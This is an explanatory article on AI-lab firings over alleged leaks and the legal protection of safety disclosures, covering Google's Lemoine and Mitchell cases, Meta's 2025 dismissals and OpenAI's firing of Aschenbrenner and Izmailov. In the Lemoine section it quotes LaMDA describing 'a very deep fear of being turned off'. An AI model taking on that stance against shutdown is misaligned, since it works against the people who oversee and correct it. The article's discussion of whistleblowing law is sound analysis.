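# Firing AI lab staff for leaks, and the protection of safety disclosures

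## What counts as a leak, and what an AI lab can lawfully forbid

AI labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, that develop the most capable artificial-intelligence models. Their employees see unreleased models, test results and internal disputes, and the labs require them to keep most of this secret. Between 2022 and 2026, Google, OpenAI and Meta fired employees they accused of passing internal information to outsiders. Some of those employees said they were really fired for raising safety concerns.

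A leak is the unauthorised disclosure of a company's non-public information to an outsider, whatever the motive. A whistleblower is a worker who discloses wrongdoing or danger at the organisation to someone who may be able to act on it. One act can be both. According to Santa Clara University's *whistle blowing in the public sector*, the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers, counts leaking evidence of wrongdoing to the media as a form of whistleblowing. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), by contrast, lists "media leaks" as an example of misconduct, but it leaves staff free to take a concern to a regulator or to Congress without telling the company first. Whether an employer may punish a disclosure depends largely on who received the information and what it contained, more than on whether it is called a leak.

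### Who receives the information

An employee who tells managers, compliance officers or the board about a concern is not leaking, because they are all inside the company. At OpenAI, staff can also use an anonymous reporting line, and the compliance team can pass a safety concern up to a committee of the board. Reporting internally does not guarantee that an employee will keep their job. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), an assessment by the non-profit AI Whistleblower Initiative, cites research in which internal whistleblowers made up over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. The figure does not prove that internal reporting is the most dangerous route, since most workers may report internally first.

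A regulator or legislature can demand documents, change the rules, and receive secrets without publishing them. LawAI, a research organisation, argues in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* that a designated government office for reports could ease the industry's worries about trade secrets.

An outside evaluator is an independent organisation that examines a lab's models or safety practices. It has no public powers and sees only what the lab lets it see. In October 2026 Anthropic told employees to share information with the staff of METR, a non-profit that is one of the best-known evaluators, except for certain categories such as model architectures (the internal designs of its models), according to the Wall Street Journal's report in Hindustan Times, *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI set tighter terms a month later. When an employee OpenAI has not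 pre-approved contacts the evaluator Apollo Research, Apollo must bring the company in before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to further employees. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Apollo's announcement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

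The same conversation with the same evaluator can therefore be ordinary work or a leak, depending on the lab's terms, and staff may not know which it is. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that employees with confidentiality agreements may fear breaching them even when they talk to reviewers the company has invited, and recommends that managers spell out what staff may share.

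Telling a journalist and telling the public directly both count as public disclosure, but a journalist can check the material, withhold the source's name and leave out dangerous details. A social media post goes out exactly as written, and nobody can take it back.

### What the information contains

Labs guard trade secrets, such as model designs, more closely than any other content, and there is a strong case for letting them. LawAI points out that if the law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could obtain a rival's model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) by hiring one person with access to them. Labs would then have less reason to pay for research.

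Keeping security details secret can protect the public as well as the lab. These details include unrepaired weaknesses in a lab's defences and methods for getting round a model's safeguards. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) separates general information about risks, which developers can publish without weakening security, from specific vulnerabilities, which should go first to those able to fix them.

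Another kind of information is evidence of danger or broken commitments, such as a worrying test result or a record that a team launched a model without a promised review. OpenAI's own examples of a proper safety concern include noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks from its models. The public has its strongest claim to this kind of information, but it is also nearly always confidential. It tends to be mixed with other information, too. A test report may also describe the model's design, so an employee who hands over the whole file discloses both.

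A personal opinion based on public facts reveals no secret, so a confidentiality agreement does not cover it. In September 2026, for example, Tomek Korbak, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote on X that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and glad to be allowed to say it, as AFP reported in The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. A non-disparagement clause does cover such remarks, because it forbids criticism of the company. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* describes one in British contracts at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, that was to last for life.

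### Why a lab seldom has to prove harm

Most American employees work at will. According to NCSL, the association of American state legislatures, this means an employer may fire them at any time, for any legal reason or none, and they may quit just as freely. Every state except Montana presumes that employment is at will, whereas most countries allow dismissal only for cause. A contract can override that presumption, but companies usually negotiate individual contracts only with senior people. A promise in a staff handbook can sometimes bind the employer too, so employers use written disclaimers to prevent this, a practice AIWI describes as standard at American technology companies. A published policy against retaliation may therefore give the employee nothing to enforce in court beyond what a statute already provides.

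Under at-will employment, a private company can in many cases dismiss someone for posting an opinion, even if the post reveals no confidential information, because the constitutional right to free speech restrains the government. There are exceptions, and the National Conference of State Legislatures names Colorado and North Dakota as states that broadly protect lawful activity outside work.

An employee who signs a confidentiality agreement also accepts a written duty not to share non-public information. Labs tend to draft these agreements broadly. According to LawAI, even a company with no wish to silence whistleblowers may choose a very broad agreement as the safe option. An employee can breach such an agreement by sharing information that would be of no value to a competitor. Courts sometimes refuse on public policy grounds to enforce these agreements against genuine whistleblowers. But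 employees cannot know in advance what a court will decide, and that uncertainty alone keeps many of them quiet.

Trade-secret law is narrower. The definition for juries in Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, from the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, has three parts:

- the information is actually secret, meaning that others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means;
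- the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret;
- it has actual or potential economic value because it is secret.

The skills an employee develops on the job are not trade secrets. A model's architecture easily fits the definition of one. The bare fact that a company skipped a safety test fits much less well, because it is hard to see what a rival would gain by knowing it.

To prove theft of a trade secret under Title 18 of the US Code, prosecutors must also show that the person intended to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and either intended to injure the owner or knew that the act would do so. The same law grants immunity to a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, provided, as LawAI explains, that the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity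 does not extend to disclosures to journalists. It also covers only liability under trade-secret law and does not protect the person's job.

A company therefore has to prove its case to punish a leak in court, but it needs no reason to fire the employee. If it chooses to give one, it can cite a breach of the confidentiality agreement or of internal procedure, even if the breach harmed no one. When OpenAI dismissed three researchers in the autumn of 2026, it told AFP that information had been mishandled "outside established company procedures" and specified no resulting damage.

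### The exception for whistleblowers

Whistleblower law forbids employers to dismiss staff for certain reasons. LawAI describes the standard case as an employee who notices that the company is breaking the law and reports it to the authorities. If the employer could dismiss that person, others would stay silent and the law would go unenforced. A disclosure that the law forbids employers to punish is called a protected disclosure, and punishing someone for making one is called retaliation.

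Whistleblower protection comes from federal statutes, state statutes and court decisions. *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*, a guide from the US House of Representatives' Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, notes that technology workers have no federal statute of their own and must look for a general one that fits. Whether any of these laws applies depends on four questions.

Whether a disclosure is protected depends partly on who made it. Nearly all the statutes cover employees, and some also cover applicants, interns or volunteers. Contractors may or may not be protected. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide for legislators, Ganz and Koch (2026) warn that if finding risks is part of someone's job, as it is for safety staff, the employer may argue that reporting a danger was routine work, not whistleblowing.

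Most whistleblower statutes protect a disclosure only if it concerns a suspected violation of law. A smaller number also protect warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, so they can cover serious harm even when nobody has broken a law.

Whether a disclosure is protected can depend on who receives it. Some laws protect only reports to particular recipients, such as Congress or an inspector general. Others also cover reports to the employee's own managers, and a few cover disclosures to the public.

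The usual standard for protecting a disclosure is reasonable belief, which Ganz and Koch describe as what a reasonable person with similar expertise would have believed in the same circumstances. An employee who turns out to be wrong can therefore still have protection.

An employee with a good answer to all four questions must still connect the disclosure to the dismissal. Under the federal Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers government employees, the employee need only show that the disclosure was a contributing factor; some other laws require more. Employers rarely give whistleblowing as their reason, so the dispute is then about whether the stated reason is a pretext that hides the real one. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the case of a senior OpenAI safety executive whom the company dismissed within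 weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI cited unrelated misconduct, which she denies. The paper argues that almost no one could prove the dismissal was retaliation, and that other employees will have noticed.

Whistleblowers who win can usually get their job back, or back pay and legal costs. Some state laws add compensation for distress and punitive damages, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. The time limit for a claim can be as short as 30 days. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that most OpenAI employees work at will and could lose lucrative future payouts if dismissed. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic engineers, with 44–57% of it in equity. They think courts would probably let a successful whistleblower recover lost shares, but the statutes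 do not expressly provide for it. Employees from abroad may also lose their visas before their case is over.

### Dangers that break no law

The standard whistleblowing case assumes a crime to report, but much of what worries AI researchers is not a crime. In a 2024 open letter quoted by LawAI, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a "right to warn", arguing that many of the risks they feared "are not yet regulated".

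Suppose a researcher works at a lab that has publicly promised to test each new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. She learns from an internal log that her colleagues skipped the test to meet a launch date. The model is now on sale. If she tells her manager, she has not leaked anything, though she may still need a statute to protect her from retaliation. If she sends the log to a state official, her protection may depend on whether the lab broke a law or only a public promise. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes nearly the same case, in which a company releases a model without following its own safety policy, as an example of conduct that may be risky without violating any existing law. California has since passed a safety statute for large AI developers, which may change the answer there.

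A law that protects warnings of danger would only partly protect an employee who reveals that her company skipped a safety test required by its own policy. LawAI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) explain that such laws consider how serious and how likely the harm is, not whether the company departed from its policy. She would need reasonable grounds for thinking the model dangerous, and the best evidence would be the results of the test the company skipped. CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, from a technology-policy centre at Princeton University, recalls a similar case in 2024, when employees went to the press about OpenAI's rushed testing of its GPT-4 Omni model. It urges Congress to widen a proposed federal law to cover reports that a company ignored its own safety protocols.

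If the researcher gives the log to a newspaper, she has even less protection. She has broken her confidentiality agreement, and most American statutes do not list the press as a recipient, so the lab could probably dismiss her even if the story were entirely true. The House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds points to federal laws that do protect public disclosure, among them the Whistleblower Protection Act for some kinds of information, but that act covers government employees, and she works for a private company. Ganz and Koch, who advise legislators against attempting such protection, therefore go too far in calling it "unprecedented in the US". Her colleagues in the European Union are somewhat better protected. According to OpenAI's policy, the law there may protect a disclosure to the media if, for instance, staff reasonably believe that the public faces an imminent or manifest danger.

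## Google in 2022 and Meta in 2025: dismissals after internal material reached the press

Blake Lemoine, a senior software engineer at Google, came to believe in 2022 that an unreleased company chatbot called LaMDA was sentient, meaning that it could feel. He took the claim to The Washington Post and published conversations with the chatbot, and Google fired him that July. He has explained in public what he disclosed and why. In February 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, fired about 20 people for sharing confidential information outside the company. Internal material from Meta had also reached the press, but almost nothing is known about the people it dismissed.

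### How Lemoine's claim left the company

Lemoine had professional reasons for talking to LaMDA. In 2021 Google was checking whether the model was safe enough to put into products, and its safety team lacked an expert on bias. Lemoine told Futurism that for one quarter his job included looking for biased answers and passing them to the team that built the model.

On 28 March 2022 Lemoine held four conversations with LaMDA about its own nature, and a colleague held five more two days later. They combined the nine into a single interview, *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022), under the heading "Privileged & Confidential, Need to Know". They wrote that they had shortened and reordered the exchanges and reworded some of their own questions, but kept LaMDA's answers verbatim, and they linked to the full transcripts so that colleagues could check. One answer describes "a very deep fear of being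 turned off". The document contains the name of an internal demo and some remarks on how LaMDA generates different personas, but very little about the model's design that a rival could have copied. The two engineers concluded that they could not settle whether LaMDA was sentient, and asked Google to investigate.

Lemoine shared the interview with top executives in April, according to CNN (2022). Live Science reports that he and a colleague also emailed a report on the subject to 200 Google employees. According to Deccan Herald, he told executives as senior as Kent Walker, the president of global affairs, that he believed LaMDA was a child of seven or eight, and he wanted Google to ask for its consent before experimenting on it. None of this was a leak, because everyone he told worked at Google.

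According to Google, Lemoine then tried to hire a lawyer for the chatbot and spoke to members of the House Judiciary Committee about the company's allegedly unethical activities (Kahn, 2022, *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'*). Lemoine told Deccan Herald that he had given documents to a US senator's office as evidence that Google and its technology discriminated on religious grounds. The next day, Monday 6 June, Google put him on paid leave for breaching its confidentiality policy.

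Google suspended Lemoine before he published his interview with LaMDA. He announced his leave in a blog post on 6 June, which CNN quoted, and Pasanek, of the University of Virginia, dates the publication to Saturday, 11 June, the day the Washington Post ran its own interview with Lemoine. Some accounts, such as Prater's *Google's AI chatbot* (2022), reverse the order by placing the leave after the publication of the transcripts. Google therefore cannot have suspended him for publishing the interview, although it may have counted the publication against him when it dismissed him six weeks later. Its complaint in early June was that he had shared confidential information with third parties, according to BusinessTech's *Google suspends engineer who claimed AI bot had become sentient*.

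### Google's reasons and Lemoine's defence

Google fired Lemoine on 22 July 2022. He broke the news a few hours later while recording a podcast with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, who reported it in *Google Fires Blake Lemoine, Engineer Who Called Its AI Sentient* (2022). In its statement, Google accused Lemoine of choosing to "persistently violate clear employment and data security policies", including the duty to safeguard product information. It did not say that the disclosures had caused any damage. On these grounds, Google could have dismissed him even if he had been right about LaMDA.

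Google also called the sentience claim "wholly unfounded". It said that a team including ethicists and technologists had reviewed his evidence and found that it did not support him. It added that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and come to a different conclusion. Google told Engadget that the model had been through 11 separate reviews (*Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient*).

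Lemoine made one of his weaker defenses in a Twitter post that Dazed reproduced, writing that Google might call the interview proprietary but that he called it a discussion with a coworker. This argument assumes what he was trying to prove, since LaMDA is a coworker only if it is a person. Even if LaMDA were a person, the argument would be weak, because companies can require staff to keep conversations with human coworkers confidential.

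Lemoine gave a stronger reason in Newsweek the following year, writing that he had leaked the conversations because he was concerned that people did not realise how capable AI was becoming (Bove, 2023, *The fired Google engineer who thought its A.I. could be sentient*). That argument does not depend on LaMDA having feelings. He also told Futurism that technology companies lobby over new rules before regulators know what they have already built. If so, the public had an interest in learning what LaMDA could do. But the same reasoning would also have justified telling a regulator or Congress, so it does not by itself show that he needed to go to a newspaper.

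Lemoine also disputed Google's motive. In his post of 6 June, he wrote that the leave was connected to an investigation of "AI ethics concerns" he had been raising internally. He said that Google's human resources department had discriminated against his religious beliefs and repeatedly questioned his sanity, and that the company had suggested he take mental health leave. If he was right, the confidentiality breach was a pretext. The timing partly supports him, since the leave began one day after he says he went to the senator's office. But he had been arguing with managers about LaMDA for months, and Google suspended him only after he took the dispute outside the company.

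Of Lemoine's actions, his contacts with Congress most resemble a protected disclosure. Religious discrimination at work is illegal, and a legislature can investigate it. Google nevertheless listed his conversations with the House committee among what Kahn calls the "provocative actions" that led to his leave. In a lawsuit, Lemoine could have argued that Google was punishing him for these conversations and not for the interview. Outsiders do not have the documents he handed over, so they cannot judge whether the documents supported his accusation.

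### Whether a claim of sentience can be a safety disclosure

Almost every prominent researcher who commented thought Lemoine was wrong. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and a leading critic of language models, called the claim "nonsense on stilts". As Kahn relates, Marcus pointed out that LaMDA had learned to predict patterns in human dialogue, so its convincing imitation of someone with feelings was to be expected and did not show that it had any. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher then at OpenAI, took Lemoine's belief as evidence of how readily people confuse intelligence with consciousness. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had tweeted that February that the large models of the day "may be slightly conscious".

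A sincere claim can deserve a hearing even if it is unpopular. Early warnings often come from a minority, so a rule that protected only what most experts already accepted would protect few of them. The stakes could also have been high. The philosophers Curtis and Savulescu wrote that Lemoine's claim, if true, would be a milestone in human history. Lemoine had told people who could act on his concern, and at first he asked them only to study the question and to seek consent before experiments. Google could have done both without delaying a product for long.

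But Lemoine's evidence was weak, and whistleblower law generally requires a belief to be reasonable as well as sincere. Early in the interview he tells LaMDA that he assumes it would like more people at Google to know it is sentient. A model trained to continue a conversation will tend to accept a premise like that. Later he remarks that LaMDA often described things it had never done, such as being in a classroom. He had seen that its statements about its own life were unreliable, yet he relied on similar statements about its feelings. By his own account he reached his conclusion "in his capacity as a priest, not a scientist", according to Bloomberg's *Google Suspends Engineer Who Claimed AI Bot Had Become Sentient* (2022). Colleagues with similar training and access to the same system did not share his conclusion.

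Lemoine's claim is also hard to call a safety disclosure because laws that protect warnings of danger mostly cover danger to the public, and he wanted to protect the chatbot. Even a well-supported claim that LaMDA could suffer would fit those laws badly. His claim is better described as an ethical concern. A company has good reason to hear such concerns internally, but Lemoine probably had no legal protection when he took his to a newspaper.

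Some of his other concerns were ordinary safety matters. Nine days after his dismissal, Business Insider published an interview in which he said that LaMDA, when asked to impersonate a Black man from Georgia, had made a remark about fried chicken and waffles, and that it had also said Muslims were more violent than Christians. Prater's article also gives Google's reply that it was taking a "restrained, careful approach". In 2023 Lemoine told Futurism about a more serious problem. He said that Google had trained LaMDA to help users with their needs, that this had led it to psychoanalyse them, and that he had warned the company this could harm people in distress. He also said that Google had scrapped a release planned for autumn 2022 partly because of safety concerns he raised. Futurism published the interview without a response from Google.

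These warnings concerned harm to users, fell within his expertise, and could be checked by rerunning the same prompts. If he had taken them to the press with test results, he would have had a much stronger claim to be disclosing a danger. But finding bias had been part of his job, so Google could have called the internal reports routine work. The public argument that summer was mostly about sentience.

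### Margaret Mitchell and the internal files

In his post of 6 June, Lemoine compared his treatment to that of Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had fired the year before. Mitchell had led the company's ethical AI team with Timnit Gebru, who left in late 2020 after a dispute over a research paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google insists she resigned, according to Fortune (2021). Mitchell, a co-author of the paper, publicly criticised Google's treatment of Gebru.

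Google dismissed Mitchell on 19 February 2021. In a statement printed in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), the company accused her of the "exfiltration of confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees", but not of giving anything to a journalist. She had downloaded and shared the files, supposedly to show that Google had discriminated against Gebru, according to The Vibes' *Google fires another lead AI ethics researcher* (2021).

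If the files did contain evidence of discrimination, Mitchell had a better subject for a protected disclosure than Lemoine did. Discrimination can be illegal, whereas he had raised concerns about LaMDA's feelings. Her protection would then depend largely on who received the files. Copying other employees' private data would count against her, since it could be a serious breach even if the files also contained such evidence. Google said that investigators and a review committee had recommended disciplinary action. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that her team received little explanation (*Google fires second AI ethics leader as dispute over research, diversity grows*, The Business Standard).

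Mitchell did not support Lemoine's claim about LaMDA. She wrote that such systems model how people express intentions in text and do not develop intentions of their own. She and Gebru say they had warned Google that people might believe the technology was sentient.

### Meta's dismissals in February 2025

Meta's crackdown became public after a staff meeting on 30 January 2025. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spoke for about an hour to a workforce of more than 70,000, and staff quickly passed his remarks to Business Insider, The New York Times and The Verge, according to The Daily Beast. 9to5Mac reported that he discussed ending the company's diversity programmes, loosening its hate speech rules and laying off people it considered low performers. He also complained to staff that "everything I say leaks."

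As a precaution, Meta had already stopped letting employees vote on which questions Zuckerberg should answer and had switched off staff comments during presentations. After the meeting, its chief information security officer, Guy Rosen, warned staff in a memo that the company would take action against leakers, "including termination". He added that Meta had recently parted with employees who had leaked confidential information and taken sensitive documents. *Meta said it would fire staff who leaked company intel* (Pringle, 2025) reports that someone promptly gave the memo to The Verge.

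On 27 February, Alex Heath of The Verge reported that Meta had fired "roughly 20" people (Roush, 2025, *Facebook parent fires 20 for leaking information*). Meta spokesperson Dave Arnold told Heath that an investigation had found them sharing confidential information outside the company, and that Meta expected to dismiss more. Meta said it tells employees when they join, and periodically afterward, that its policies prohibit leaking internal information "no matter the intent".

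Meta sent the same statement to Quartz but did not disclose what the employees had shared or with whom. heise online's *Due to leaks to the media* connects the dismissals with press stories about unannounced products and internal meetings. The connection is plausible, since Meta had been complaining about such stories for weeks. But "outside the company" could also mean a competitor or a friend, and Meta offered no public evidence that these employees had spoken to reporters. It is also unclear whether the 20 include those Rosen had mentioned in January.

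None of the dismissed employees is known to have made a safety claim. The known leaks from that period were mostly about company politics and future products. Zuckerberg's remarks on hate speech mattered to the public, because the new rules affected what people could say on Meta's platforms, but the reports of the meeting describe no suppressed test result or hidden danger. Still, the employees' silence is weak evidence about their motives, because anyone who came forward to explain a leak would also have been admitting to it.

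Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, seems to have thought that some leakers wanted to change company policy. He told staff in February that people expect a leak to put pressure on management, and that "the opposite is more likely". Meta's rule would have applied even if one of the 20 had been trying to warn the public. Few people in the industry would find the rule unusual. The technology writer Gruber (2025) wrote that just about every successful company he knew of fired leakers.

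Google applied much the same rule to Lemoine, but outsiders can read the interview, compare the dates and decide for themselves whether his reasons were good enough. For the Meta dismissals, they have only the company's word that it investigated and found the right people.

### Disputes in 2026 that involved neither the press nor safety

AI companies also invoke confidentiality in cases that involve neither the press nor a safety warning. In 2026 OpenAI told staff that it had fired an employee for using its confidential information on prediction markets such as Polymarket, where people bet on future events, according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI did not identify the employee or the trades.

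In January 2026 the start-up Thinking Machines Lab dismissed its co-founder Barret Zoph. Siegler noted that a source close to the company alleged he had shared confidential information with competitors, and that WIRED could not verify this with Zoph. According to The Independent's *Co-founder of $12 billion AI startup fired after relationship with junior colleague*, Zoph said the company had fired him only after learning that he planned to leave, and called any suggestion that it had cited unethical conduct to him "false and defamatory". Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, which hired him, told its staff that it did not share the concerns about his conduct.

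## OpenAI in 2024: the firing of Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov

In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner has described the accusation against him in detail, unlike the people Meta dismissed a year later. He says OpenAI objected to a planning document he had shared with three outside researchers, and that he would have received only a warning if he had not earlier sent the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI denies that his security concerns led to his dismissal. Izmailov's account is almost entirely unknown.

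### The claim that they leaked to journalists

The Information, a technology news site, first reported that OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. It cited one person with knowledge of the situation and said it was not clear what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner belonged to the superalignment team, which OpenAI had set up in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems far more intelligent than people. Izmailov worked on AI reasoning and had earlier spent time on the safety team. Hemmadi (2024) summarised the report on 12 April in *OpenAI reportedly fires two staff for information leaks*. According to McKay, in *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers for Alleged Leaking*, OpenAI made no public comment and neither researcher answered requests for comment.

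Gizmodo, citing The Information, later wrote that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner "for allegedly leaking information to journalists". It omitted "allegedly" when describing Izmailov's firing. But The Information's opening account of the dismissals does not identify who received the information. McKay and Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* both relay the report and add that an internal investigation preceded the firings, but neither mentions journalists.

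The claim may have come from guesses about Q*, a secret OpenAI research project. *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough* (Hetzner, 2023) describes a November 2023 Reuters report that researchers had alerted the board to a breakthrough on Q* just before it fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* said the content of the alleged leak was unknown, but suggested Q* because it was the only major recent leak and the two men's work fitted it. Futurism wrote that the pair were "said to be linked to company secrets going public". Neither outlet offered evidence that either man had spoken to a reporter, and other people at OpenAI also worked on reasoning and safety.

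Aschenbrenner says that the leak allegation concerned only the planning document and that its recipients were researchers. He dates the document to a couple of months after the superalignment announcement, which would put it before the Q* stories. He has an obvious interest in making the leak sound minor, but OpenAI did not accuse him of talking to a journalist when it publicly disputed his claims. Later profiles, such as *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (Goldman, 2025), give the official reason only as leaking internal information. No public evidence supports the claim that he leaked to a journalist. The same claim about Izmailov is equally unsupported, but it is harder to rule out because nobody has said who received the information.

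### The security memo and the dismissal

Aschenbrenner gave his account of the firing in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In 2023, he had written an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of senior managers, and says most of them found it helpful.

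A few weeks later OpenAI had what Aschenbrenner calls a major security incident, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members. Within days, he says, managers made it clear that they were very unhappy about this. Apparently the directors had been pressing them about security. The human resources department formally warned him for sharing the memo with the board. He says someone there also told him that worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive.

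In spring 2024 a lawyer took Aschenbrenner aside for a conversation that he says quickly turned adversarial. The lawyer asked for his views on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence, including how secure it should be and whether the government should be involved. The lawyer also asked whether he and the superalignment team were loyal to the company, and what he had been doing when the board removed Altman. OpenAI then spoke to a couple of his colleagues and fired him. He says the company had gone through all his digital records and found the leak there.

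By Aschenbrenner's account, OpenAI's main reason for firing him, and the one it gave employees, was the leak. It also called him unforthcoming because he could not at first remember who had received the document. And it objected to how he engaged on policy, noting that he had told outside researchers, including someone at a think tank, that AGI would become a government project.

Aschenbrenner says OpenAI also told him that the earlier warning he received over the memo was the reason this was "a firing and not a warning". Elsewhere in the interview he goes further and calls the memo a major reason for his dismissal.

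### What was confidential in the planning document

Aschenbrenner describes the document as a day's brainstorming about the preparedness, safety and security measures that OpenAI would need on the way to AGI. He shared it as a Google Doc from his work account. He says he checked it for sensitive information beforehand and removed a reference to a future computing cluster. It still linked to internal slides, which the outsiders could not open. He says staff at the time often sent safety ideas to external researchers for feedback.

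When Aschenbrenner pressed OpenAI to say what was confidential, it pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028 and not setting timelines for preparedness. He replied that the planning horizon was already public and that Altman said this sort of thing in public all the time. OpenAI had announced in July 2023 that the superalignment team would aim to solve the core technical problems of controlling superintelligence in four years (by July 2027), a goal quoted in Hindustan Times' *Ex-OpenAI employee on why he was fired*.

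This is a good answer about the dates, but a deadline for a research programme is not quite the same as the year a company expects AGI. An internal planning date can also be sensitive even when executives mention similar dates in public, because outsiders can learn from it which of those remarks the company is acting on.

His answer also leaves out the second half of the line. If he wrote that OpenAI was planning for AGI without setting timelines for being prepared, he revealed a possible gap in its safety planning. The gap may well have been non-public, but a rival would have gained little from knowing about it, and the outside researchers could have given useful advice on it.

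Aschenbrenner took some care by deleting the reference to the cluster, but he decided for himself what outsiders could see and does not mention asking permission. If OpenAI required approval, sharing even a harmless document could have broken the rule. He says that sharing like this was accepted practice, and that the few dozen former colleagues he has spoken to all found the dismissal "insane", but they were reacting to his version of events. Examples of colleagues who had shared similar documents without punishment would be stronger evidence.

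### OpenAI's reply

Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports that OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment on the interview. A month later, the company replied to The New York Times, which had learned of a hack that took place in early 2023. The hacker took details of OpenAI's technology from an internal discussion forum but did not reach the systems where the company builds its models. *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), in the version published by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, reports that executives told staff and the board but not the public or the FBI.

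OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, said that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation". She added that it disagreed with many of the claims he had since made about its work, including his description of its security. In the statement the newspaper printed, she did not dispute his description of the planning document or say what else he had leaked.

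Her denial conflicts with his claim that the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. It conflicts less clearly with his narrower claim about the warning, because OpenAI might say that it welcomed his concerns and punished him only for how he circulated them. That distinction would matter little if he was punished for telling the board.

Bourgeois also said that OpenAI had dealt with the hack and informed the board before Aschenbrenner joined. Aschenbrenner says the incident that prompted him to contact the directors happened a few weeks after he wrote the memo, when he already worked there. If both statements are true, there were two incidents. If the hack were the incident he meant, Bourgeois's statement would seriously damage his account. The Times treated the two as one, and Fortune (2024) repeated that the hack had led to the memo. Patel's transcript now has a footnote explaining that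 an item previously linked at that point was not the incident Aschenbrenner meant. He did not identify the incident in the interview, so OpenAI's answer about the hack may not address his account.

### OpenAI after the board crisis

The dismissals came five months after the board fired Altman, who soon returned as chief executive despite the board's resistance. Ilya Sutskever, who co-led the superalignment team, had played a key part in removing him. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024 after an investigation cleared him. The Information described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Sutskever, and called the two firings among the first staff changes to become public since Altman rejoined the board.

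Aschenbrenner was also one of the few employees who had not signed a letter demanding that the board resign and Altman return. He told Patel that the directors probably should have resigned because they had lost the staff's trust, but he objected that the letter did not call for an independent board to replace them. He says he was pressured to sign. He did not say when he sent his memo to the board, so it is unclear whether the directors who read it were those who fired Altman or their successors.

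Two of the directors who fired Altman have since testified about how little the board could rely on management. Helen Toner said the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to the Daily Journal, and Tasha McCauley said her dealings with Altman had made her doubt whether she could trust him, according to Courthouse News. Both were on the losing side of the crisis, and they testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Still, if management was withholding information from directors, an employee had good reason to take a security warning to them directly.

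OpenAI was also trying to control what its staff did with its information. In January 2024 it was advertising for an "insider risk investigator" at a salary of $225,000 to $275,000. A copy of the advertisement, OpenAI's *Insider Risk Investigator*, lists the duties as analysing "anomalous activities", investigating suspicious behaviour with the legal and HR departments, and overseeing controls against data loss. Futurism connected the job with the leaks that had followed the board crisis. OpenAI presented it as part of a commitment to the White House, and the duties suit preventing theft at least as well as pursuing people who talk to reporters.

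No public evidence links the investigator's post to either dismissal. Aschenbrenner had been asking for better protection against theft, and a company that wants to prevent theft has to monitor its employees. He could reasonably object to how OpenAI used what it found in his files, but he has a weaker case against the search itself.

### Izmailov's silence

Izmailov has not given a comparable public account. He now works at Anthropic and teaches at New York University. His speaker biography for a 2025 research conference mentions his contributions to OpenAI's o1 reasoning models and his work with the superalignment team, but not how he left (ICLR, *Keynote 6*, 2025). The topics listed for a podcast he appeared on two years after his dismissal include the culture at OpenAI but not the firing (Turck, *The Evaluators Are Being Evaluated*, 2026).

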